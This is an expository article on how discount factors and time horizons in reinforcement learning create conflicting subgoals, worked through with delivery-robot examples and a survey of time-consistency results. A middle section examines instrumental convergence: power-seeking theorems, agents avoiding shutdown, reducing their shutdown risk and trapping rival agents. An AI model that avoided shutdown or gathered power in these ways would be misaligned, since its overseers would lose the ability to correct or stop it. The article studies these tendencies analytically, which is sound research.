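# How goals with different time horizons create conflicting subgoals in AI agents

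## Goals, time horizons and subgoals

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of one or more goals. These goals can differ in how far ahead they reach. A delivery robot may have to drop off a parcel in the next few minutes and keep its battery working for as long as the robot stays in service. Usually these goals are compatible, but sometimes the best next step for one is the wrong next step for the other, even when some plan would satisfy both. It is not obvious that the difference in time horizon causes these conflicts.

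People face this problem too. In *Temporal Discounting*, a University of Edinburgh lecture on cognitive science, Peters (2025) gives the examples of wanting a piece of cake but also wanting to lose weight, and of wanting to watch one more episode but having to get up early. Peters remarks that such conflicts are most noticeable when the rewards arrive at different times. For artificial agents, the problem has a mathematical form that comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward.

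### States, actions, rewards and policies

*Reinforcement Learning*, an early survey of the field by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes the standard model. At each step, the agent observes the *state* of its environment (such as a robot's position and battery level), takes an *action*, and receives a numerical *reward*. The action moves the environment into a new state, and the cycle repeats. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. A policy is *stationary* if it always assigns the same action to the same state, regardless of the time or what happened before.

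Designers express a goal through rewards. For a delivery goal, the reward might be 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 at every other moment. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest *return*, which is the total reward from now on, or the average total if chance affects the outcome.

### How far ahead an agent looks

A total that runs on forever may be infinite, which makes plans hard to compare. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards. A reward t steps away counts γ to the power t as much as the same reward now, where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. The return becomes

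r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 when it is one step away, 0.81 at two steps and about 0.35 at ten. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ), which researchers use as the agent's *effective horizon*, or roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. A γ of 0.9 gives 10 steps and a γ of 0.99 gives 100. When γ is close to 1, small changes in it change the horizon a lot. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) chose a series of discount factors whose horizons roughly double each time, and the step from 256 to 512 raises γ only from 0.996 to 0.998.

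This horizon is only approximate, because discounting shrinks the weight on future rewards but never reduces it to zero. At γ = 0.9, the first ten steps carry only about 65% of the total weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) contains a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen fraction of the weight. At γ = 0.9, covering 95% takes 29 steps.

Changing γ alone can change what an agent does. In a small world that Samiei and her coauthors built, the agent stands at a fork. The left branch pays 10 at once, and the right branch leads to a delayed reward with a discounted value of 200γ⁴. At γ = 0.4 that reward is worth 5.12 and the agent goes left; at γ = 0.5 it is worth 12.5 and the agent goes right. At a second fork, the left branch again pays 10, but the right one pays nothing, then 50, then minus 50. The agent goes left at γ = 0.2 because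 the 50 is discounted too heavily, and right from 0.3 to 0.7. From 0.8 upwards it goes left again because the later loss counts nearly as much as the gain. A longer horizon therefore gives more weight to later costs as well as later rewards.

Another kind of horizon is a fixed deadline, where the agent adds up its rewards for the next h steps at full weight and ignores everything after that. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend this model for systems with a hard deadline and point out that the best policy is generally not stationary, meaning it may change as time runs out. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the last seconds of a game.

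The choice between these models can matter as much as the length of the horizon. In an example from the survey by Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent has three possible first actions. With a deadline of five steps, the actions are worth 6, 0 and 0, so the agent should take the first. With γ = 0.9 and no deadline, they are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the agent should take the second. If only the average reward per step over the very long run matters, the third is best.

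### What a discount factor stands for

So far, γ has been a parameter that somebody sets. The setting can mean any of three things.

The discount factor can express a real preference. Economists usually read it as a measure of how willing someone is to trade present consumption for future consumption, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains.

The discount factor γ can also account for the chance that the task ends. Dewanto and Gallagher give the examples of somebody shutting down a robot and an engine failing. Suppose there is a 10% chance of shutdown at every step. An agent that adds up its rewards at full weight until the shutdown then has the same expected total as an agent with γ = 0.9 that runs forever. Its average lifetime is 10 steps, which equals the effective horizon.

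Often γ is a computational convenience. It keeps the sums finite, guarantees that common algorithms converge, and reduces the noise in learning. Dewanto and Gallagher call this *artificial* discounting because γ is part of the solution method and does not describe the task.

How to interpret a conflict between horizons depends on why the discount factor γ was chosen. If γ expresses what somebody wants, changing it changes the goal, so a conflict that disappears after the change has not been resolved. If an engineer picked γ to make training stable, a conflict that disappears with a different γ was a by-product of that choice, and removing it doesn't change the goal.

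### Goals and subgoals

A *subgoal* is a state or task that an agent pursues because it helps to reach a goal, not for its own sake. Charging is a subgoal for most robots. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a goal as a state that carries reward and a subgoal as one that carries *value*, which in reinforcement learning is the reward that the agent can expect to collect from that state onwards.

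A state can have high value even if its reward is zero or negative. In one example, an agent moves through three states in a row. The first gives no reward, and the middle one gives a reward of −1. The last gives a large reward, M, then sends the agent back to the start, where it must wait a long time before it can try again. The sensible policy is to accept the −1 and pass through the middle state to reach the last. But suppose someone carelessly gives the middle state a small bonus of M/20 because being there tends to lead to good outcomes. If the wait at the start is long enough, the best policy under the new rewards is to stay in the middle state forever, which is the worst possible outcome under the original rewards.

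A subgoal's value depends entirely on what follows it, and the goal's time horizon determines how much of what follows counts. Two goals with different horizons can therefore lead to different subgoals.

### A robot with two goals

For example, a robot is at its charger with two steps of battery left. A full battery lasts five steps, and charging takes one step. The robot has to deliver a parcel by step 4 to a customer two steps away, and the trip back takes another two steps. It also has a standing goal to keep running and never end up with a flat battery away from the charger.

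It can leave at once or charge first.

| Step | Deliver first | Charge first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | at the charger, 2 left | at the charger, 2 left |
| 1 | halfway, 1 left | at the charger, 5 left |
| 2 | **delivers**, 0 left | halfway, 4 left |
| 3 | stuck at the customer | **delivers**, 3 left |
| 4 | stuck | halfway back, 2 left |
| 5 | stuck | at the charger, 1 left |

The robot gets stranded if it delivers the parcel first. Charging first meets both goals, since the parcel arrives at step 3, one step before it is due, and the robot gets home with one step of battery left.

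A planner that scores only this delivery assigns a reward of 1 to arrival, discounted by γ = 0.9 per step. Leaving now takes two steps and is worth 0.9² = 0.81, while charging first takes three and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, so the planner picks "go now".

A planner for the standing goal makes the opposite choice and charges first. It scores 1 for every step, including the present one, on which the robot has charge left, and it has a long horizon (γ = 0.99). Delivering first gives the robot two such steps, for a discounted total of 1.99. Charging first, and returning to the charger whenever necessary, keeps the robot charged indefinitely, for a discounted total of 100.

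Goals are *jointly satisfiable* if at least one policy meets an acceptable level of each. Two goals are in *subgoal conflict* if the best plan for one and the best plan for the other begin with steps that the agent cannot both take. The robot's goals are both jointly satisfiable and in subgoal conflict, because the conflict is only between the best plan for each. The parcel is still on time if it arrives at step 3, but arriving at step 2 scores higher on the delivery goal.

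This differs from what people often mean by conflicting goals. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes a "static" view in research on software agents, in which goals conflict when no plan can achieve them all. An agent with such goals has to give up at least one, but the robot can achieve all of its goals if it considers them together when choosing its actions.

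The same structure appears in engineering problems. *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026) concerns a delivery drone that cannot deliver while its one battery recharges on a charging pad. In one case, where starting a recharge takes time, charging just enough for the first trip completes the two deliveries at minutes 5 and 10, while charging for both trips at the outset completes them at minutes 6 and 7. A scheduler that considered only the first delivery would choose the first schedule, which finishes the second delivery three minutes later. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) includes a package-delivery problem with deadlines in which the best plan likewise sends one of two robots to charge before it delivers.

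### The equal-horizon test

The robot's delivery planner looks ten steps ahead and its battery planner looks a hundred, which may explain why their goals conflict. We can test this by giving both goals the same horizon while keeping the world and the rewards fixed. If the conflict disappears, the difference in horizons caused it; otherwise, something else did.

*Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who own a hotel together. If they leave it as it is, each earns $3 million a year. If they expand it, each pays $1 million once and earns $6 million a year from the following year on. Alice discounts at γ = 2/3 per year and Bob at γ = 1/3, which gives them effective horizons of 3 years and 1.5 years. Expanding at once is worth $11 million to Alice and leaving the hotel alone is worth $9 million, while for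 Bob expanding is worth $2 million and leaving it alone is worth $4.5 million. Alice therefore prefers to expand and Bob prefers not to, even though both would receive the same payments.

If the two owners have the same discount factor, they no longer disagree, because their rewards are identical. Which plan they agree on depends on the factor they share. By the same formula, the two plans break even at γ = 4/7, so both owners expand if the factor is higher and stay put if it is lower.

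The robot's two goals, by contrast, conflict even when they share a horizon, at any γ between 0 and 1. If the battery planner's γ is lowered to 0.9, charging first still scores higher, by 10 to 1.9. If the delivery planner's γ is raised to 0.99 instead, leaving now still scores higher, by 0.9801 to 0.9703. That gap is smaller than before, but leaving now scores higher for the delivery planner at every γ in the range because γ² is always larger than γ³.

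The conflict arises partly because discounting rewards finishing early, while the deadline only requires finishing on time. A theorem in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) shows that if the reward comes at a fixed final step, regardless of when the agent succeeded, discounting multiplies every plan's score by the same amount and cannot change their order. If the episode ends on success, discounting favours plans that succeed sooner, even when they are no more likely to succeed. If the robot receives its delivery reward at step 4, both plans score 0.9⁴, about 0.656, so charging first no longer lowers the delivery score.

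The conflict also arises because the delivery planner leaves out the other goal, so its score doesn't account for a flat battery. A single planner that adds the two scores, both at γ = 0.9, chooses to charge first, because that earns 10.729, while delivering first earns 2.71.

### Three ways for horizons to differ

"Different horizons" covers three situations, and the test applies to them in different ways.

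An agent with only one goal can still come into conflict with its later self if its weighting of time shifts. A fixed discount factor γ prevents this. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) illustrates ordinary discounting with someone who takes $1 today over $1.10 tomorrow, and who will also take $1 in a hundred days over $1.10 a day later. Other ways of weighting the future can reverse such a choice as the date approaches, and *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that they lead to inconsistent policies. The agent then lacks *time consistency*, meaning that the plan that looks best today no longer looks best when its later steps come due.

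An agent may also have several goals, each with its own fixed discount factor. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) imagines a household robot that serves a married couple, and sees no reason why husband and wife should be equally patient. He proves that goals with different discount factors generally cannot be combined into a single Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the current state and action. This obstacle disappears if the factors are equal. Much of the existing theory excludes goals with different discount factors, because the standard definition of a decision problem with several objectives has a separate reward for each objective but a single discount factor, γ, for all of them. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) set out this definition in *It's a matter of timescale* and argue that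 one problem can contain effects on several timescales. For example, a firm that schedules work with toxic substances must consider both doses that can do harm within a day and small doses that can do harm over months.

Finally, an agent may break its work into subtasks, and a subtask's horizon may stop when the subtask ends. Researchers call one common form of subtask an *option*. "Drive to the customer" could be an option that ends on arrival. If scoring also stops then, arriving with an empty battery is as good as arriving with three steps of charge left. The robot's delivery planner has this defect. A larger γ does not help, because it only gives more weight to later rewards, and this subtask has none after arrival.

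## How an agent's horizon decides which subgoals it pursues

With a single parcel to deliver, the robot's delivery planner preferred to leave without charging at every discount factor. That changes if the deliveries keep coming. Suppose a new parcel is always waiting at the charger and the robot earns 1 each time it delivers one. If it leaves at once, it makes one delivery at step 2 and then sits at the customer's door with a flat battery, so this plan is worth γ². If it charges first, it delivers at step 3, drives home, charges again, and delivers every five steps from then on. That plan is worth

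γ³ + γ⁸ + γ¹³ + … = γ³/(1−γ⁵).

Charging first is better when this exceeds γ², which simplifies to γ + γ⁵ > 1. The two plans are equally good at γ ≈ 0.755, an effective horizon of about four steps.

| γ | Effective horizon | Go at once | Charge first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 steps | 0.25 | 0.129 |
| 0.755 | about 4 steps | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.81 | 1.78 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 0.98 | 19.8 |

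The goal and the world are the same in every row, so the horizon alone determines whether charging is a subgoal.

This complicates the equal-horizon test. The battery planner, which scores 1 for every step with charge left, prefers to charge first at any γ above 0. If both planners use γ = 0.5, they have the same horizon but still disagree. They agree if both use 0.9, and also if the delivery planner uses 0.9 and the battery planner 0.99, although the battery planner then looks ten times as far ahead. Here, the planners agree when the delivery planner looks more than about four steps ahead, so matching their horizons helps only if the shared horizon is longer than that.

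### Subgoals that pay late

Many other subgoals reduce reward now and increase it later, such as buying equipment, collecting information, repairing a machine or keeping a second route open. In a simple model that covers most of them, an agent earns r per step, but it can stop earning for k steps and then earn a larger amount, R, on every later step. Stopping is worthwhile if γ^k is greater than r/R.

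A ten-step repair that doubles the agent's earnings is worthwhile when the discount factor γ is above 0.933, an effective horizon of about 15 steps. If the same repair raises earnings by only 1%, γ has to be above 0.999, a horizon of about 1,000 steps, so a given horizon can be long enough for one subgoal and far too short for another.

Some goals never justify gathering resources first. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the delivery. No discount factor changes this, because nothing after the delivery counts, and the same was true for the robot with one parcel.

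### When a longer horizon stops mattering

As γ rises, the repeated-delivery robot switches policies once, at 0.755, and never switches back. More generally, the mathematician David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every problem with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that is optimal for every γ from some point up to 1. Researchers call such a policy *Blackwell-optimal*.

*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) outlines the proof. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards. A finite MDP has finitely many stationary policies, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, such as γ³/(1−γ⁵). The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. Two policies can swap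 places only at those values. Above the largest of them, across all pairs of policies and all starting states, the ranking is fixed.

Grand-Clément and Petrik also prove that every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal when γ is above a threshold they call the *Blackwell discount factor*. This threshold can be very close to 1, and is 0.999 for the ten-step repair that adds 1%.

If an agent has two goals and both discount factors are already above this point, lengthening or equalising the horizons doesn't change the best plan for either goal. If the plans still clash, the conflict comes from the goals themselves or from how the designer scores them.

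The theorem requires a finite problem. If a prize grows by 1 for every step the agent waits before taking it, the best plan keeps changing however close γ gets to 1. The best time to take the prize is after about 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and after about 100 at γ = 0.99.

At γ = 1, researchers often compare plans by their average reward per step. *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems* (Jonsson, 2020) compares a stream of rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … with a stream c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. Both average 1 however large c is, so the average doesn't separate them. With discounting, the first stream is better only if c is below 2/(1+γ), a limit that approaches 1 as γ does. Similarly, a robot that maximises its average reward could sit at the charger for a million steps before its first delivery without lowering that average. Such a robot has an extremely long horizon, but its score doesn't depend on how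 quickly it starts delivering.

### Subgoals that many goals share

Each subgoal discussed so far has served one known goal. Omohundro (2008) and Bostrom (2012) argued that some subgoals serve almost any goal, so we could predict them without knowing what an agent ultimately wants. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates: staying in operation, protecting one's current goals from change, and gaining resources, information, better reasoning and more options. Staying in operation, for example, serves almost any goal because a robot can't fetch coffee, or do much else, once somebody has destroyed it.

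Bostrom defines convergent instrumental subgoals as useful for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations," without mentioning how much the agent cares about the future. But most of these subgoals take a long time to become useful, so the range of final goals they serve should depend on the agent's horizon.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of the argument into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They measure an agent's position by a quantity called POWER. To calculate a state's POWER, they consider many possible reward functions, find the best achievable return from that state under each one, subtract the reward for the state itself, and take the average. They then multiply by (1−γ)/γ so that the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

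In their main example, an agent can shut down for good, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. Each room has two inner states. On the right the agent can stay in either of them, but on the left it can stay in only one and has to leave the other after each visit. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, since the agent is stuck with whatever reward it finds there. The right room has 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random rewards. The left room, measured from the state where the agent can stay, has

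(2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

Near γ = 0 this is also 2/3, and it falls to 7/12 at γ = 1. A very short-sighted agent has no reason to prefer the right room because the left room's drawback appears only at the second step.

### Which theorems need a long horizon

Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by taking any reward function, shuffling which state gets which reward, and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each option.

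One group of results holds at every γ. If the paths available after one action include a relabelled copy of all the paths available after another, and the agent can't reach the states on those paths any other way, then the first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. The proof swaps rewards to pair each reward function that favours the smaller set of paths with one that favours the larger set. However, the copy has to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues describe the necessary symmetries as hard to satisfy.

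Their results for average reward apply much more widely. Average reward depends only on the state or cycle where an agent ends up, not on how long it takes to get there. If an average-reward agent has enough alternatives, most reward functions lead it to avoid any given dead end. Shutdown is usually modelled as a dead end, so such agents tend to avoid it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, they tend not to walk straight into a ghost, even under reward functions unrelated to the normal score.

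Turner and colleagues prove less about agents with γ just below 1. POWER varies continuously with γ, so an action that strictly increases it at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They left open whether such actions are also optimal for most reward functions at those values. For any single reward function, Blackwell's theorem implies that if every policy with the best average reward avoids shutdown, so does every optimal policy once γ is high enough. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

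*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) restates the theorems and applies the result that holds for every discount factor γ to shutdown in the two-room example. The result doesn't cover this case. Shutdown gives the same reward at every step from the first, but each room has an entrance where the agent can't stay, so no path into a room exactly copies shutting down.

In such a case, a longer horizon can make the agent much more likely to avoid shutdown. Suppose shutdown gives the same reward at every step, while the alternative is a hallway that gives a reward once and leads to nine rooms, where the agent can stay forever in the room with the highest reward. If all the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent with discount factor γ avoids shutdown with probability (1−γ)/2 + 0.9γ. This is 50% at γ = 0, 70% at γ = 0.5 and 86% at γ = 0.9, and it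 approaches 90% as γ approaches 1.

An action that leads to more POWER is not always the better choice, even with a very long horizon. Turner and colleagues construct a case where one first step keeps three end states within reach and another keeps only two of the same three. The first step leads to more POWER (3/4 versus 2/3), but it is optimal for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a longer route to the best end state.

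### Mazes at different discount factors

Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for every cell of several grid mazes, using discount factors (γ) from 0.01 to 0.99. At γ = 0.01, all the junctions in a maze had roughly equal POWER, corridors had less, and dead ends had the least. At γ = 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the middle.

Two junctions in one of the mazes offer the same number of moves, but the far corner is at least 10 steps from the first, while every cell is within 7 steps of the second. A short-sighted agent therefore has about the same POWER at either junction, but a far-sighted agent has more at the second. The same pattern appeared in an irregular maze with 220 cells.

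These calculations describe an agent that doesn't yet know where its reward will be. It has a reason to leave a nearby junction for the centre of the maze only if its horizon is long. If an agent had two such goals with different horizons, staying at the junction could be better for one and moving to the centre better for the other. Equal horizons would remove this conflict.

A longer horizon can also create conflict between agents. If valuable positions become fewer as γ rises, far-sighted agents with unrelated goals have more reason to compete for the same ones. When Harris put two agents in a maze, a new subgoal appeared at long horizons. It became valuable for one agent to be able to trap the other in a dead-end corridor. In the case Harris describes, the agent was better off not trapping the other, because it would have lost too many of its own options by doing so.

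### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

Gallow's main objection is that something can be useful to have without being worth the effort of getting it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. An agent's horizon partly determines how much that time matters.

To test instrumental convergence, Gallow assumes that an agent's goals are random and asks which choices become more likely. He finds that the agent leans towards only three kinds of choice: those that leave less to chance, those that preserve its goals, and those that lead to more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute the second in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

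Gallow illustrates the preference for later choices with a game. Each day the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. With ten prizes of random value and no discounting, it takes the first prize only 10% of the time. Adding a discount factor, which Gallow's version doesn't have, makes the agent much less willing to wait. If prizes are worth a random amount between 0 and 1 and each day of waiting halves their value, it takes the first prize about 73% of the time, because a short-sighted agent usually won't accept a day's delay to keep its options open.

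A preference for more choices can also lead an agent to risk its own survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives it gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so an agent with random goals is more likely to play. When commenters on a draft asked about plans to gain power, Gallow replied that two of the tendencies he had identified work against each other. There are more such plans, but they also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

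Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis. In his model, an agent with random goals picks a branch of a decision tree and cares only about the final outcome. If one branch can lead to every outcome that another can, and to others as well, the agent is more likely to pick it. Survival usually meets this condition because a surviving agent can still choose to do nothing. So does free information, because the agent can ignore it.

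But many pairs of branches can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. The other branch lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that dislikes only one outcome prefers the first branch, and an agent that likes only one prefers the second. Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, since such power would serve almost any goal.

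Tarsney's model has no discounting, so a long horizon can't explain his results. An agent with any horizon may as well keep an option if it gives up nothing by doing so. The horizon matters when keeping the option means giving up time or reward now, as it usually does.

Thorstad doubts that any of this predicts extreme behaviour. Agents have several goals, and one goal can rule out a means of achieving another. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He also questions the counting of reward functions. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting, most reward functions would now favour entering it. Either designers can easily contain the agent this way, or the agent would treat all those states as much the same, so counting them is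 a poor guide to what it would do.

### Do short-sighted agents have these subgoals?

An agent with a very short horizon can still have such subgoals, unless γ = 0 and the future has no weight at all. Suppose the robot starts with one step of charge left instead of two. If it leaves at once, it never delivers anything, so charging first is better at any γ above 0. Even at γ = 0.1, an effective horizon of barely one step, charging is worth about 0.001 and leaving is worth nothing. Discounting removes a subgoal only when the agent can get a reward sooner without it. A fixed deadline can remove a subgoal even when there is no faster route to a reward. If rewards after step 2 don't count, for example, charging is worth nothing either.

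An agent's horizon also affects how strongly it avoids shutdown. For an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step and has discount factor γ, continuing to run after the current step is worth γ/(1−γ). This is 1 at γ = 0.5, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. The short-sighted agent still has a reason to avoid shutdown, but it will give up much less reward to do so.

The reason an agent discounts also matters. One agent may have γ = 0.9 because it prefers earlier rewards, and another because it has a 10% chance of being shut down at each step. The two behave identically until one of them finds a way to make shutdown less likely. If each step earns a reward of 1, cutting the chance of shutdown to 1% would raise the second agent's expected total from 10 to 100. The first agent's preference for earlier rewards would still limit what it could gain from a longer life.

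In online discussions, some AI safety researchers object for a different reason. They think competent planning may itself lead to long-term aims. Even a short-term planner has to understand things that last, such as rocks and buildings, and the same understanding works for long-term plans. They accept that an agent could think well about the distant future without caring about it, but they doubt that anyone knows how to build such an agent, and they expect training to produce the thinking and the caring together.

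Others reply that knowing a rock will still be there in a century is no reason to care about it, and that an agent can coherently prefer one paperclip now to a hundred later. They are right within the mathematical model, where the discount factor γ is separate from the agent's knowledge of the world, so agents with the same knowledge can make different plans if they have different values of γ. But the model takes γ as given. A designer who trains an agent on short-term rewards chooses the γ used in training, but the agent may learn goals with a different horizon. Only experiments, including those that train language models on short horizons, can show how much the two differ.

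## Why an agent with one goal can reverse its own plans

An agent that doesn't use a fixed discount factor may abandon its plans, even if it has only one goal and nothing unexpected happens.

Suppose an agent gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+t), a rule known as *hyperbolic discounting*. It must choose between a reward of 10 at some step and a reward of 15 one step later.

| Steps until the 10 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 15 |
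|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 | 7.5 |

Five steps ahead, the agent plans to wait for the 15. When the 10 is in front of it, it takes the 10.

The reversal happens because the weights fall steeply at first and slowly later. Delaying an immediate reward by one step halves its weight, but the same delay to a reward five steps away reduces its weight by only a seventh. An agent with a fixed γ would need γ = 1/2 to match the first trade-off and γ = 6/7 to match the second, which correspond to effective horizons of 2 and 7 steps. In general, the hyperbolic agent treats a one-step delay that starts t steps from now as if its horizon were t + 2 steps, so it becomes more short-sighted as a choice approaches. Matching the horizons of different goals can't fix this, because the conflict is between early and late evaluations of the same goal.

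With a fixed discount factor γ, the agent compares 10 with 15γ, and delaying both rewards equally multiplies both values by the same number. So it waits if γ is above 2/3, however far away the rewards are.

People often behave like the hyperbolic agent. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of many people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. An artificial agent might discount this way because its designer copied human preferences, or because it adds up several goals with different discount factors.

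### When an agent keeps to its plans

In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting (a fixed γ) is the only kind that never leads to a reversal.

Lattimore and Hutter consider a more general agent, whose discount function may change as it gets older. Write dₖ(t) for the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward that arrives at step t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each k, there is a constant αₖ such that

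dₖ(t) = αₖ d₁(t) for every step t from k onwards.

In other words, each later discount function must be proportional to the first one over the dates that remain.

Proportional weights are enough to prevent reversals because multiplying every plan's score by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. They are also necessary, because otherwise the relative weight of some pair of dates changes over time, and there are two rewards on those dates that would make the agent reverse its plan. In the example above, the earlier date counts 7/6 as much as the later one from five steps away, and twice as much when it arrives. The larger reward is 1.5 times the smaller, between those two ratios, so the agent switches from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one.

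Strotz's result follows if we add *time invariance*, meaning that preferences depend only on how far off rewards are, not on the date or the past. Let w(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away. One step later, the same reward is t − 1 steps away, so its weight is w(t−1). Consistency requires the new weights to be proportional to the old ones, so w(t) must equal some constant γ times w(t−1) for every t. Starting from w(0) = 1, this gives w(t) = γ^t.

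Without time invariance, many other kinds of discounting are consistent. For instance, an agent could use the weights 1/(1+t) but always count t from when it was switched on. Five steps later, it still gives the two rewards weights of 1/6 and 1/7, so it still prefers the 15 and waits for it. But its preferences depend on its age, so a copy switched on at that moment and given the same choice would take the 10.

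### Moving windows and fixed lifetimes

If an agent gives full weight to every step up to a limit and ignores the rest, its plans stay consistent when the limit is fixed but may become inconsistent when the limit moves.

In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent can wait or take a prize, which ends the game. The prize is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent with a sliding window of two steps counts only the present step and the next. At the first step it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 next and waits. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. It always plans to take the prize at the next step but never does, so it receives nothing.

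An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten steps also waits at first, but it plans from the start to take the prize at step 10, when its time runs out. It follows this plan and receives 10/11.

A fixed lifetime meets the condition on discount functions because the weights on steps 1 to 10 stay at 1 until those steps have passed. The sliding window fails it because the weight on step 3 is 0 at the first step and 1 at the second, and multiplying 0 by a constant cannot give 1. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) gives its agents a fixed lifetime to avoid this problem.

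Many game-playing programs use a sliding window, searching a fixed number of moves ahead. Lattimore and Hutter think serious reversals are rare in these programs, presumably because few games offer a prize that keeps growing while the player waits. They also prove that small departures from consistency, such as rounding errors, do little harm. The loss, judged by the agent's first discount function, is limited by how much the weights change over time. An exponential discount function cut off after enough steps is therefore nearly as good as the full one.

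Discounting inside the window can also help. If the agent with the two-step window applies γ = 0.9 to the second step, it waits twice and then takes the prize of 3/4, because the next prize is worth only 0.72 after discounting. An agent with γ = 0.9 and no window does the same.

### Three agents and a café

An agent whose preferences shift can ignore the shift, plan around it or prevent it from mattering. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) illustrates the first two with Alice and Beth, who are looking for somewhere to eat. Both discount hyperbolically, and when they set out, both would rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. The shortest route to the café passes a doughnut shop, and a longer route avoids it. A second branch of the shop is slightly closer to where they start than the first.

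In a simplified version, a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and a meal at the café is worth 27. The short route passes the doughnut shop at step 4 and reaches the café at step 6, while the long route reaches the café at step 8. The nearer doughnut shop is three steps away on a separate road.

Alice is *naive*, meaning that she plans as if she will always rank her options as she does now. At the start, the café is worth 27/7, or about 3.86, by the short route and 3 by the long one. The nearer doughnut shop is worth 2.5, and the one on the short route is worth 2. She takes the short route, intending to walk past the doughnut shop.

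| Step | Doughnut on the way | Café by the short route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.86 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

Her preference reverses at the shop door, and she goes in. At the start, she had ranked this outcome the worst of the four. Even if she had only wanted a doughnut, she would have done better to go to the other branch, which was closer.

Beth is *sophisticated*, which means she correctly predicts her later choices. She works backwards from the door and sees that she would go in, so the short route would lead to a doughnut worth 2. The long route leads to the café and is worth 3, so she takes it. Without a long route, she would go to the nearer doughnut shop. If the café were worth more than 30, she would take the short route, correctly expecting to resist going in.

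Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define an agent that binds itself in advance, a type Evans and colleagues don't include. Skalse and Abate call it *resolute*, and other researchers call it *precommitted*. It chooses the best plan by its preferences at the start and sticks to it. In the café example, it takes the short route, walks past the shop and gets the full 3.86. Its policy may not be stationary, because what it does in a place can depend on when it set out. For example, a resolute agent that started at the shop door would go in.

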